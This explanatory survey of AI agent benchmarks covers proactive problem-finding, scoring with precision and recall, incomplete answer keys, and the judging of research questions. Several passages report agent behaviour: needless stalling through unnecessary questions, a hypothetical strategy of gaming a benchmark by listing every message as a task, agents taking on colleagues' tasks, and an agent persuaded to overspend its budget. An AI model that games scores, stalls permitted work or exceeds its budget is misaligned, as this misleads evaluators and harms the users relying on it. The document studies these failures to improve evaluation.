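Beating an offer of 40 coins with 50 gives a tightness of 1, and beating it with 200 gives 0.25. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano were the tightest players, at about 0.4, but both finished in the lower half. They spent carefully in challenges but did not complete enough sets.

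Evaluators can also use logs to find differences between agents with equal scores. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with language models in a bargaining game. People playing with people achieved a similar surplus to models playing with models. The models made cautious, generous proposals that other models usually accepted, while people proposed trades that fitted norms of fairness but were rejected more often. A generous model might do worse against people who take advantage of it, and an evaluator could not tell this from the similar totals.

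The main score in a test of the office's assistant could be the value of its contracts over a year, minus what it spent to get them. Before the test, the evaluator should choose a few measures from the logs, such as broken promises and attempts to overspend the budget, and report them separately. Searching hundreds of measures afterwards would almost certainly turn up some that fit the ranking by chance.

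### Does skill in games carry over to work?

There is little direct evidence that results from these games carry over to real work. Müller and Müller consider their results relevant to procurement, but say that nobody has tested whether the same mistakes appear in other economic settings. Their ranking broadly agrees on the best and worst models with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. It disagrees more with an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came second among the models in Cattle Trade, but the index puts it last among the models they compare. The game therefore seems to measure something that the index doesn't, but this doesn't show that it matters at work.

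Andon Labs also runs real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, six models and more than $14,000 in sales, but the sample is small and sales figures don't show profit. Futurism describes another real trial, at a newspaper's offices, in which an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Claude Opus 4.6 later did well in the simulation, but it was a newer model, so the two results don't show whether simulated success predicts real success. To test that, evaluators would have to run the same models in both settings and compare the rankings.

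Until someone does this, failures in games are probably more informative than successes. If an agent bids money it doesn't have in a game with clear rules, it needs a spending check before it handles a real budget. Even agents that avoid this mistake may give in to a persuasive colleague who wants a PlayStation. The office could test for both problems by giving its assistant a small budget, several suppliers and a few unreasonable requests from staff.

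## Testing whether an agent finds problems nobody has pointed out

An office manager who has forgotten that she promised a client some figures won't ask her assistant about them. Three tests check whether an agent can find hidden problems like this one. Each case in PROBE, published in October 2025, contains one hidden problem. Cases in TIDE (June 2026) contain several, and in AutoBuddy-Bench (November 2026) the agent must also do the work it finds.

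### One hidden problem per case

Each of PROBE's 1,000 cases is about a partly invented office worker. Pasternak and colleagues started from real LinkedIn profiles and had GPT-4.1 add coworkers, priorities and working habits. GPT-4.1 then made up a "bottleneck", a problem that matters to the worker and can be fixed with a single action. It also wrote the worker's emails, calendar entries and documents. Some of these contain evidence of the problem, often in fragments, and the rest are distractors. A typical case has about 80 documents totaling 108,000 tokens, and about 25 possible actions, only one of which solves the problem.

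The agent has to identify the documents that contain the evidence, describe the problem, and specify an action and its details, such as who should get an email. A program checks the documents. An LLM judge gives the description 1 point if everything is right, 0.5 if only minor details are wrong, and 0 if an essential detail is wrong, such as who is causing the delay. A wrong action scores 0, and the right one scores 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on its details.

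GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with an average of 0.40 for the action. Pasternak and colleagues describe this as 40% end-to-end performance, but the average includes half points, so each model completely solved at most 40% of the problems. A test that asked only for a description of the problem would have rated GPT-4.1-mini equal to GPT-5 (both scored 0.42), but GPT-4.1-mini was much worse at finding the evidence and scored only 0.20 for the action.

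People also found the task hard. Three annotators worked on cases cut to about 1,000 tokens, with the distractors removed and the evidence summarized. They averaged 0.71 for the description and 0.67 for the action, and one scored only 0.46 for the description. Pasternak and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the length of the material. That is plausible, but running the models on the same short cases would test it more directly.

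Every PROBE case contains exactly one problem, so the agent never has to decide whether there is anything to report or whether to keep looking after it finds a problem.

### Several problems, number unknown

TIDE's test data remove part of this simplification. The first part has 30 workspaces, made with an extended version of PROBE's method. Each workspace contains four to six problems, for a total of 150. The second part has 20 snapshots of real Python projects, with 146 bugs in total. Each snapshot has between 2 and 41 bugs and up to 646 functions to search.

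A model asked to list every problem in one pass tends to stop after the obvious ones. *TIDE* therefore searches in rounds. In each round, the model's prompt includes the problems found so far, and the model looks for new ones. The search ends when the model finds nothing new or reaches the limit of ten rounds for workspaces or three for code. The prompt also contains templates, which are short descriptions of typical problems taken from solved cases. For example, one template describes two conflicting versions of a source document shortly before a deadline.

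The table shows how well GPT-5 mini identified the hidden problems, measured by coverage. Each hidden problem gets the score of the report that best matches it, or zero if no report matches, and coverage is the average of these scores.

| Method | Workspaces | Code |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 47.9% | 11.2% |
| Independent passes, as many as there are rounds | 27.2% | 10.2% |
| Rounds, without templates | 65.9% | 10.6% |
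| Rounds, with templates | 67.6% | 17.3% |

In workspaces, nearly all of the gain comes from telling the model what it has already found. Ten independent passes with the same budget as the rounds kept returning the same one or two problems. In code, rounds alone led the model to more of the buggy functions, but it needed the templates to explain the bugs better. Even with both rounds and templates, the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, covered only 22% of the bugs.

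Searching in rounds costs about 44 cents per workspace, compared with 5 cents for one pass. An agent that gets ten attempts has an advantage over one that gets a single attempt, so an evaluator comparing models should either give every agent the same number of calls or report the cost next to the score.

### A simulated company

Chen and colleagues build AutoBuddy-Bench from a short description of a company. Their software generates employees with dated job histories, projects and access rights, then six months of events, such as training runs that finish and reports that come out. It stores everything in a graph that records when each fact was true, so a program can look up who held a job or what a record contained on any date. It then turns the graph into mailboxes, chats, calendars and files, and a language model writes the documents.

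The tasks come from the events. In one, a colleague asks an employee to send every unsent invoice with a balance of at least 1,500 to the customer's billing address, and to confirm by email. Code identifies the qualifying invoices from the records. The test has 120 tasks for 44 employees. Fifty-four of the tasks require a document or message, 49 involve business systems such as invoicing, and the other 17 are about research jobs or staff numbers.

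The agent works on one employee and one date at a time. It first gets read-only access to the workspace and lists the tasks that the employee still owes, citing the messages and records that support each one. A program matches a listed task to a real one if the agent has cited the message that contains the request. This matching method would not work for good research questions, because there is rarely a message that requests them.

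For each match, the agent starts a new session in which it can make changes. It gets its own notes on the task but not the official version. Afterwards, a program compares the workspace with its earlier state. An email counts only if it reached the right mailboxes, and an invoicing task passes only if the agent changed every record it should have and no others. Documents can earn partial credit, with half the credit given for containing the required facts. The end-to-end score is the average result over all tasks, counting any task the agent never found as zero.

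Finding the tasks is easier here than in a real office. Someone has requested each one in writing, whereas the conflicting reports in TIDE may have gone unnoticed. The harness also uses the dates of the real tasks to set a search period, which it gives to the agent.

### Where weak and strong models fail

Chen and colleagues ran 17 models three times each. End-to-end scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70. These are the averages for seven of the models:

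| Model | Tasks found | False alarms | Execution of found tasks | End-to-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.7% | 12 | 0.739 | 0.698 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 53 | 0.698 | 0.680 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 7 | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.1% | 74 | 0.676 | 0.635 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 13 | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.7% | 43 | 0.430 | 0.297 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.3% | 127 | 0.471 | 0.234 |

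The weakest models lose credit mostly because they don't find the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed half of them, which accounts for 65% of the credit it lost. Models in the middle of the ranking find most tasks but often don't carry them out. For five of these models, only 72–78% of attempts produced the right kind of change, such as a sent email or an updated record.

The five best models missed only three to nine tasks, and most of the credit they lost was for mistakes in doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the failed computing jobs but reported them in a chat instead of the requested email. Claude Opus 5.5 shared a document with one colleague but not with the three outside contacts who needed it. Tasks in business systems made up about 40% of the test but accounted for about half of the credit these models lost.

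Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models fail later in the job. This follows partly from the scoring, since a model must find at least 70% of the tasks to reach 0.70. But GPT-6.1 Sol found the most tasks and still came seventh, because it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was stuck in 41% of the tasks it attempted. The top scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 7%.

Some of these questions were unnecessary. In three tasks about a list of risks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine attempts with the material available. Other questions are easier to defend. GPT-6 Luna received two requests on the same day, from the same colleague, with different rules for which invoices to send. It asked which rule applied and sent nothing, and it scored zero because the answer key treats the requests as separate jobs. A manager might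 prefer that question to a batch of wrong invoices. A fairer test could have a simulated colleague answer the question, then subtract a little from the score for the interruption.

### Precision and recall

As formulas, precision and recall are:

precision = real problems reported / (real problems reported + false alarms)

recall = real problems reported / all real problems

Claude Opus 5 found about 117 of the 120 tasks, so its recall is 117/120, or 0.975. It also raised about 53 false alarms, which were items that the employee did not owe, so its precision is 117/(117 + 53), or about 0.69. GPT-5.6 Sol found almost as many tasks with only 7 false alarms, for a precision of 0.95.

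Papers often combine the two measures into F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Claude Opus 5 scores 0.81 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.96. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, which may not suit the user. Someone looking for safety faults would probably accept many false alarms to find one more real fault, while a busy office manager might soon stop reading a list with many false alarms.

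Some types of false alarm can also do more harm than others. Of the 1,663 false alarms across all runs, 60% were requests that somebody had already answered, 28% were requests addressed to a colleague, and the rest did not correspond to any request. Grok 4.7 mostly reopened finished work, which wastes time. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often took on other people's tasks, which could do real damage. In one case, it listed a colleague's request to restart failed computing jobs as its own user's work.

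### When it pays to list everything

If Claude Haiku 4.5 had gone on to restart those jobs, the test would not have shown it, because the agent carries out only the listed tasks that match real ones. False alarms therefore don't affect the end-to-end score. Grok 4.7 came fourth with 74 false alarms.

An agent could exploit this by listing every message as a task. If it then found all 120 tasks and did the extra ones as well as the others, its end-to-end score would rise to its execution score. GPT-5.5 would go from 0.631 to 0.686 and move from fifth place to second. Claude Haiku 4.5 would double its score, from 0.234 to 0.471, and match Claude Sonnet 5. The extra tasks are probably harder, so the real gain would be smaller. The false alarms would not lower the agent's score, but AutoBuddy-Bench does report precision, so a reader who checks it would notice them.

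TIDE's F1 score does not penalize an agent for inventing problems, because it ignores any report that matches no hidden problem. For each problem with a match, it counts only the best report. Suppose a workspace has five problems and an agent describes four of them perfectly. Its recall is 0.8, its precision is 1, and its F1 is 0.89. If it also reports 46 invented problems, TIDE's F1 is still 0.89. With the usual definition, precision would fall to 4/50, or 0.08, and F1 to 0.15.

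This probably affects TIDE's results. GPT-5 mini searched for an average of 9.2 rounds per workspace, with one new problem requested each round, although workspaces contain only five problems on average. At least three reports per workspace, on average, must therefore have been false, repeated or missing from the answer key. *TIDE* plots retrieval precision separately for this model, and templates improved it, but the F1 scores in the main results don't show that false alarms are rare.

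The simplest remedy is to count every unmatched report and publish precision next to recall. This takes almost no extra work when the program already has the list. If one overall score is necessary, the evaluator can subtract a penalty for each false alarm to reflect the user's effort in dealing with it. Claude Opus 5 did the equivalent of about 82 complete tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol about 78, a gap no larger than the usual variation between runs, but Claude Opus 5 also raised 46 more false alarms. If the penalty is more than about a fifteenth of the value of a finished task, GPT-5.6 Sol is the better assistant. Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol unless the penalty is as large as the value of a finished task. The penalty is hard to choose, so an evaluator should set it before the test and show how the ranking changes with other values.

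A large competition has used such a penalty. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems looked for security flaws in software and repaired them. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a team with 50% accuracy on a challenge lost 6% of its points there, and one with 40% accuracy lost 13%. These figures fit the formula

share of points kept = 1 − (1 − accuracy)⁴

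Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before the accuracy penalty, but only 32% of Theori's repairs were correct, and the penalty moved it to third place, behind Trail of Bits in second. Even so, the formula is lenient. A team with 10% accuracy would keep about a third of its points, so submitting many guesses could still raise its score if doing so more than tripled the number of correct answers.

AutoBuddy-Bench also lacks cases with nothing to find, because every employee and date in it comes with at least one task. *ProEvent* (2026), a test of agents that keep a timetable up to date, measures how often an agent acts when no action is needed and how often it does nothing when action is needed. An agent that always acts gets a perfect score on the second measure and the worst possible score on the first.

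Deciding when an agent should have stayed quiet can require human judgment, which is expensive. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 experts judged 8,000 responses from ten models in everyday situations, including moments when the right response was to do nothing. Of the responses they rejected, 61% came too early or went too far. Qwen3.8-27B hardly ever held back and never failed to act when it should have, but the experts accepted only 55% of its responses. They accepted 73% of the responses from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which held back 30% of the time. Testing each new model would require people to judge another 800 responses. Only one expert judged each response, so the results don't show how often experts would disagree.

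### Real problems missing from the answer key

Counting every unmatched report as a false alarm creates a different problem, because some of those reports may be right. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of models that check each other's work, uses 150 planted errors as its answer key, so correctly reporting an error that was there before the planting counts as a false alarm. The same can happen in PROBE or TIDE if the model that wrote the distractors accidentally gave two of them different dates for the same meeting and an agent reports the conflict. AutoBuddy-Bench reduces this risk by labelling every message, calendar entry and file, but the labels can only be as complete as the simulation behind them.

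Even an answer key written by experts can miss many problems. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared 136 problems that experts had found in 50 proposed code changes with the comments of 20 automatic review tools. There were 41 concerns that at least three independently developed tools had raised but the experts had not listed. Many of the most common concerns were real bugs, including a counting error that ten tools reported, although the tools could also share a mistake. The experts' list also contained at least three entries that were wrong or debatable.

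Suppose a tool makes 100 comments, of which 60 are in the answer key and 20 are about real problems missing from it. Its measured precision is 60%, but its true precision is 80%. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues argue that an incomplete key makes recall look too high, but the effect depends on how many of the missing problems the tool found. If all 41 concerns are real, adding them to the key would lower the recall of a tool that found none of them from 60/136 (44%) to 60/177 (34%). The tool that found 20 of them would have a recall of 80/177 (45%), almost the same as before.

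One easy remedy is to add a third category. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a judge labels each code-review comment as confirmed by a human reviewer, plausible (correct but not in the key) or fabricated, and plausible comments don't count as inventions. This avoids penalizing an agent for finding something new, but it again encourages agents to submit many comments, because true but trivial ones aren't penalized either. A limit on the number of comments would help. The labels also depend on the judge, which may accept a convincing comment that is wrong.

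Evaluators can also add the missing problems to the key. They need several models to do this, since each finds different problems. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), another code-review test, only 11 of the verified comments were found by three models independently, and a large share came from just one. Accepting only what several models agree on would leave out many real problems, but checking everything takes a lot of human time. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues report that each new pass over the same 50 code changes found real problems that earlier passes had missed, so the key may never be complete. Evaluators also have to rescore old results after each addition.

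A reported problem is much easier to check when the agent can prove that it exists. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a team could submit an input that made the software crash, and a program could confirm the crash. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a repair system built for the competition, notes that teams could therefore earn points for real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The seven finalists found 25 of these and repaired 12. Repairs were harder to check, because experts had to read them. Some office problems allow a similar proof. An agent that reports conflicting figures could cite both documents, and a program could check that the numbers differ. A broken promise is harder to prove, because the manager might have kept it by telephone, with no written record.

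If an agent has real users, the evaluator can judge its findings by what they do in response. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues collected more than 500,000 code changes on GitHub and counted a tool's comment as useful if the developer then acted on it. This method needs no expert-written key, and the data stay current. But more than half of the changes showed no human activity after the review, so it is unclear whether the developer disagreed with the comment or never read it. The method also counts a good suggestion as bad if the developer postponed it, and it misses problems that everyone overlooked. Its rankings of the tools correlated fairly well with those from the expert key on precision (a rank correlation of 0.69), but not at all on F1. Using it for the office's assistant would also require recording how the manager deals with her mail.

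A small team could instead have people read a random sample of the unmatched reports. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 reports, of which 600 match the key. People read 50 of the other 400 and find that 10 are real problems. That suggests about 80 real problems among the 400, and raises the estimated precision from 60% to 68%. With a sample this small, the true figure could be from about 64% to 73%, but the estimate is still better than one that counts all 400 as wrong. The readers should not know which agent wrote each report, and the evaluator should sample every agent's reports the same way.

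## Testing whether an agent asks research questions worth asking

The manager's broken promise is a fact, so an evaluator can check whether an agent reports it and calculate precision and recall. A research question is neither true nor false, and it can be clear, new and answerable without being worth anyone's time, so the evaluator needs another way to tell good questions from bad ones.

Solving a problem that someone has already posed is a different ability from asking a question worth researching. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. But people had already stated both conjectures, Riemann's in 1859, and mathematicians already agreed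 that they mattered. According to *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), research agents in general are automating more and more of the work, while people still choose the problems.

An agent's progress on problems it is given is weak evidence that it can choose good ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but its benchmark supplies the problem and tests only the other two skills. A model that matches an expert's score with half the computing for experiments is rated as having twice the expert's taste. On this measure, the taste of frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. They might be improving just as fast at picking problems, but this benchmark doesn't measure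 that.

### Four ways to judge a question

| Method | A question is good if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Experts find it new and exciting | Experts disagree and can't know where it will lead |
| LLM judge | A model rates it highly or prefers it to another | The judge may reward the wording |
| Later research | Scientists go on to study or answer it | Scientists follow fashions, and the test takes years or relies on a past that models may remember |
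| Success in a controlled world | Answering it helps the agent complete a task | The world is much simpler than real science |

The best-known expert ratings come from a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, who recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing and compared ideas from people and models. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, calls it the most rigorous study of its kind but objects that such ratings record opinions at the time, which no later event can prove wrong. This is a real limitation, but ratings are available within weeks, and experts can give credit to a good question that nobody ever pursues.

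An LLM judge is cheaper, but it may give high ratings more easily. *SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) presents a system that records what the methods in a set of papers assume and where they fail, then looks for gaps, such as a method that works only under an assumption that a neighbouring problem violates. Five frontier models rated its problem statements above those of an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, on all but one criterion. However, the criteria included how clearly a statement sets out its assumptions and handles ambiguities, and SGHA's output format requires it to list both. The ratings therefore measure how well the system writes up a problem more than whether the problem is worth solving.

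A model can correctly judge that a research question is new but write about it as if it were partly studied. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their written answers. Building the answer from Astra's separate judgment and from checks of each cited paper raised the 8% to 95%. An evaluator should therefore ask an LLM judge for an explicit verdict on novelty instead of inferring one from a written review.

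### Hypotheses from unfinished evidence

HypoArena, released in July in *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model can propose explanations worth checking before anyone has reached a conclusion. If a model is shown sudden server errors and fragments of a log, for instance, a good answer would suggest several possible causes, such as a memory leak or a deadlock, and explain how to check each one.

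The 988 cases come from finished documents, including research papers, financial filings, accounts of computer outages and official accident reports. An agent built on GPT-5.4 removes the conclusions and any hindsight about causes but keeps the facts. For research papers, it also gathers background from earlier literature. Another agent checks that the result doesn't give away the original hypothesis. Experts reviewed 60 cases and passed 92% of them, but only 80% of the biomedical ones.

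Many hypotheses could be reasonable for the same case, so an LLM judge compares two models' answers at a time, once in each order, and a statistical model converts the verdicts into ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1,654) and Claude Opus 4.6 (1,653) were practically tied for first, followed by GPT-5.4 (1,631). The hypotheses drawn from the original documents, which were entered anonymously, came fourth (1,591). Kimi K2.5 came last (1,290).

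The judge also scored answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, with less useful results. In the scientific subjects, 95–98% of the scores were 4 or higher, and the original documents' hypotheses came first overall. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues calculate that the ratings from paired comparisons spread models out 430 to 725 times as widely, but this ratio means little because the two scales have different units. Domain experts provided better evidence for the paired method when they judged 1,500 pairs and ranked the contestants almost exactly as the judge had (a rank correlation of 0.98). The agreement was much weaker in biomedicine than in finance, and agreement on the overall ranking doesn't show that the judge can pick the better of two particular hypotheses.

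Giving models a set of 12 analysis techniques to choose from raised Kimi K2.5's score by 88 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60. In some transcripts, models thought of several plausible explanations but left most of them out of the final answer. An evaluator who reads only the final answer would conclude that the model never had those ideas.

A HypoArena case averages about 3,000 tokens, and someone has already decided that its facts belong together and need explaining. The test therefore measures how well a model interprets an anomaly more than whether it would notice one in a year of ordinary records.

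### Letting later research decide

Mao's method, historical backtesting, uses the scientific literature itself as the judge. It has six steps, shown here with the settings from a trial on the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system:

1. Choose a cutoff date. The trial used 31 December 2020.
2. Generate questions using only papers from before the cutoff.
3. Freeze the questions, so that nobody can reword them after seeing what happened next.
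4. Collect later papers separately, here from 2021 to 2026.
5. For each question, retrieve the eight later papers whose titles and abstracts are most similar to it.
6. Have a judge, GPT-4.1, read these abstracts and give the question two labels, citing only the retrieved papers.

One label records whether later work answered the question, partly addressed it, posed it independently without resolving it, or did not address it. The other records whether later work supported, refuted or weakened the question's premise, or left it plausible. Some questions have no premise that anyone would dispute.

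The labels are separate because a question can succeed when its premise turns out to be wrong. Before 2021, an influential analysis found surprisingly little water in the atmosphere of the planet HD 209458 b. One frozen question asked whether the shortage was real or an artifact of the analysis. Three later analyses found a normal amount of water, so the labels are "answered" and "refuted". Mao counts this as a success because the question was about an accepted result that turned out to be false.

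In the larger of two trials, Mao compared several ways of producing questions. Each produced 125 questions, except copying open questions from review papers, which produced 49. "Engaged" covers every outcome except "not addressed".

| Source of the questions | Engaged | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked for valuable open questions | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Open questions copied from review papers | 92% | 22% | 0% |
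| "Does this hold?" about highly cited papers | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Conflicting evidence, in a fixed template | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Conflicting evidence, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Random papers, in a fixed template | 73% | 11% | 0% |

For the two rows on conflicting evidence, a simple program, without a language model, looked for pairs of abstracts about the same object in which one reported a substance and the other did not find it. In one version, GPT-4.1 then turned each conflict into a question.

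Direct prompting scored highest on engagement largely because its questions were broad. Only 5% of them named a specific object, compared with 95% of the questions that GPT-4.1 wrote from conflicting evidence. There will always be papers that touch on a question about how to understand such atmospheres better. The judge also reported engagement too readily. When Mao paired questions with papers retrieved for a different question, the judge still reported engagement 20% of the time, compared with 74% for the right papers.

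The answer rate is harder to raise with vague questions. By this measure, direct prompting was not clearly better than asking about random papers, while questions from conflicting evidence did much better. This doesn't prove that they were more valuable, because when two papers conflict over a planet, astronomers are probably already trying to settle the disagreement, and a deeper question might take twenty years to answer. Direct prompting might also do better if the prompt asked for specific disputes. Mao acknowledges that testing one prompting strategy on one family of models can't show what language models are unable to do.

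Another objection is that GPT-4.1's training data included many of the "future" papers. Mao therefore repeated the test with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. Nearly all the papers published after the last cutoff were too recent to be in that training data. The answer rate for direct prompting was about 15% for the first three cutoffs and 16% for the last, and the questions from conflicting evidence kept their lead. Memory of later papers therefore seems to explain little of the result, although each method had only about 50 questions per cutoff.

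### Two raters, two sets of labels

All these percentages depend on GPT-4.1's labels. To check them, Mao had two human raters and several models label the same 90 questions. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that two raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. If two raters each answer "yes" at random 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of the items on average.

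The two people chose the same label about 42% of the time. Chance agreement was about 30%, so their kappa is (0.42 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.17. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same outcome for 67 of the 90 questions, a kappa of 0.60. But the models' agreement with the professional human rater was only between 0.17 and 0.26, and newer models did no better than GPT-4.1. Agreement between models doesn't show that their labels are correct, because they may agree as a result of having learned similar habits.

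Mao concludes that the label definitions are at fault, since careful readers can't apply them consistently. That is likely, but the evidence comes from only two human raters, and two astronomers might agree more often. One rater was a professional annotation team, and the other was a non-expert who had worked on one of the tested systems but labelled the questions without knowing which system had produced them.

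Mao therefore treats a figure such as 39% as specific to the judge that produced it, and compares only figures from the same judge. The main finding, that questions from conflicting evidence got more answers than those from direct prompting, was the same with GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo as judges. But all three judges are OpenAI models and could share a preference for sharply worded questions. The human labels can't rule this out, because Mao selected the 90 questions to have a similar mix of labels for each system. Having experts label a random sample of questions from both methods would test the comparison directly.

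### Questions frozen until 2031

Mao has also prepared a test that no current model can pass by remembering the answers. It consists of 200 questions, 50 from each of four automatic methods, based on 9,133 papers published between 2015 and 17 August 2026. Mao published the questions on that date with digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change. Papers published from January 2027 to December 2030 will determine the outcomes, and nobody may collect them before 2031. The four-and-a-half-month gap before the scoring period excludes most papers that were already close to publication.

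The plan will probably need better labels, and it allows for them if someone develops them in time. The questions are also public, so an astronomer could read one and decide to work on it, and the method would then get credit for a prediction it had helped make come true. The judge is a commercial model that may no longer be available in 2031.

Some tests make quicker use of later research by checking how closely a model's choices match those of scientists. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature up to 2025 and compared them with work published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Giving them more context about the field or collecting more proposals didn't help much. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026),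 models read the papers that had inspired a research question and wrote five questions of their own. All the models scored between 1 and 2 for overlap with the original, where 1 means the same topic but a different question.

These results show that models choose differently from researchers, but not that they choose badly. A proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 might be poor, or it might be better than what people did. A test that rewards similarity to researchers' choices can't distinguish these cases, and many original scientists would have scored poorly on it. *Proof of Time* (2026) avoids this problem by having models forecast what will happen to existing work, such as its citations and awards. These forecasts have clear right answers, but they test whether a model can recognise promising research, which is easier than thinking of it. Citations also depend on an author's fame and the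 size of the field.

### Questions that help to build something

In a controlled world, a question is worth asking if the answer helps the agent succeed. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, April 2026) introduces SciCrafter, a test set in the game Minecraft. An agent has to build circuits that light lamps in a given pattern, such as all at once or one after another. Simple wiring can light four lamps together, but to light 64, the agent has to know that a signal fades with every block it crosses, and that a component called a repeater restores the signal but adds a delay. An agent that doesn't realise it is missing this knowledge will keep rearranging the wires.

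There are 25 tasks, and each model tried each one eight times. In each attempt, it could test its circuit up to 50 times. Zhou and colleagues then added help in stages. They first gave hints about what to investigate, such as "signal flow direction", without revealing the answer. They then added a second agent that ran careful experiments and recorded the findings in a fixed format. These are the success rates for five of the eight models:

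| Model | No help | With hints | With hints and experimenter | Remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0% | 52.5% | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 37.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |

The table supports only a modest version of Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that strong models are increasingly held back by failing to identify what they don't know. Hints helped the best and weakest models about equally, adding 26.5 and 27 percentage points. The failures that remain after all the help, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to applying knowledge, are still the largest part of every model's shortfall. But missing the right question accounts for 36% of Gemini 3 Pro's total shortfall, compared with 30% for Qwen3-32B and 17% for Qwen2.5-72B,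 mainly because Gemini is better at building solutions.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the hints may also have helped by alerting the agent that it had something to find out. Researchers could separate these effects by adding a condition where they tell the agent only that it lacks some important knowledge and should experiment. If this worked nearly as well as the specific hints, the models' main weakness would be a failure to stop and investigate, and a general instruction might fix it. None of the tested models is newer than 2025, so the success rates are probably out of date.

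### Deleting the question from an existing test

Many benchmarks give an agent a dataset and a question about it. *Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) turned 40 such tasks into open-ended ones by removing the question, the expected answer and the suggested analysis. The agent receives only the data, a description of the variables and a limit of 40 code runs, and has to report whatever it finds worth claiming. With data on reading speed and dyslexia, for example, it might investigate whether reading faster reduces accuracy more for dyslexic readers than for others.

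This is an easy way to make an open-ended test, and each dataset is already known to support at least one sensible question. The variables still partly reveal that question because someone chose them with a purpose in mind. For example, a table with columns for reading speed, accuracy and dyslexia suggests what to ask.

With no answer key, an LLM judge gives each claim two scores from 1 to 5. Support measures whether the agent's analysis backs up the claim, and value measures whether the claim adds anything important to a basic first look at the data. A claim counts as high-quality if it scores at least 4 on both. Three of the five tested agents show why both scores are necessary:

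| Agent | Support | Value | High-quality claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 4.78 | 1.44 | 16 of 351 |
| SAGA | 3.80 | 2.66 | 52 of 250 |
| StatefulDiscovery | 3.76 | 3.09 | 64 of 261 |

OpenEvolve's claims were nearly always correct because they were so modest. About a fifth only described the files or their format, and most of the others were simple summaries or associations between two variables.

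StatefulDiscovery, the team's own agent, keeps a record of its hypotheses, evidence and open questions. Its share of high-quality claims was only about four percentage points higher than SAGA's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the judge directly compared all the claims each agent made for a task, it preferred StatefulDiscovery's in 31 of 40 tasks and SAGA's in two. Memory seems to matter here too, since without its external record the agent made claims that were just as valuable on average but less well supported, and only 24 were high-quality.

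Two human raters with relevant backgrounds scored samples of 120 claims, and their scores had rank correlations of 0.86 for value and 0.81 for support. These correlations aren't directly comparable with Mao's much lower kappa of 0.17, because a rank correlation can be high even if one rater is always stricter, while kappa, as Mao used it, counts only identical labels as agreement. The task was probably easier as well, because the raters judged finished claims instead of deciding whether years of later research had answered a question. The LLM judge's scores differed from the human average by about 0.6 points, enough to move many claims across the threshold of 4, so the average scores are more trustworthy than the exact number of high-quality claims.

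### A broad conclusion from one model

In *TruthInsightBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also give agents data without a specific question, but they reach a much broader conclusion. Their 40 tasks, published in September, come from peer-reviewed studies in ten fields. The agent sees the data and a neutral research goal, but not the study's conclusions. An LLM judge then checks the agent's claims against 29 criteria.

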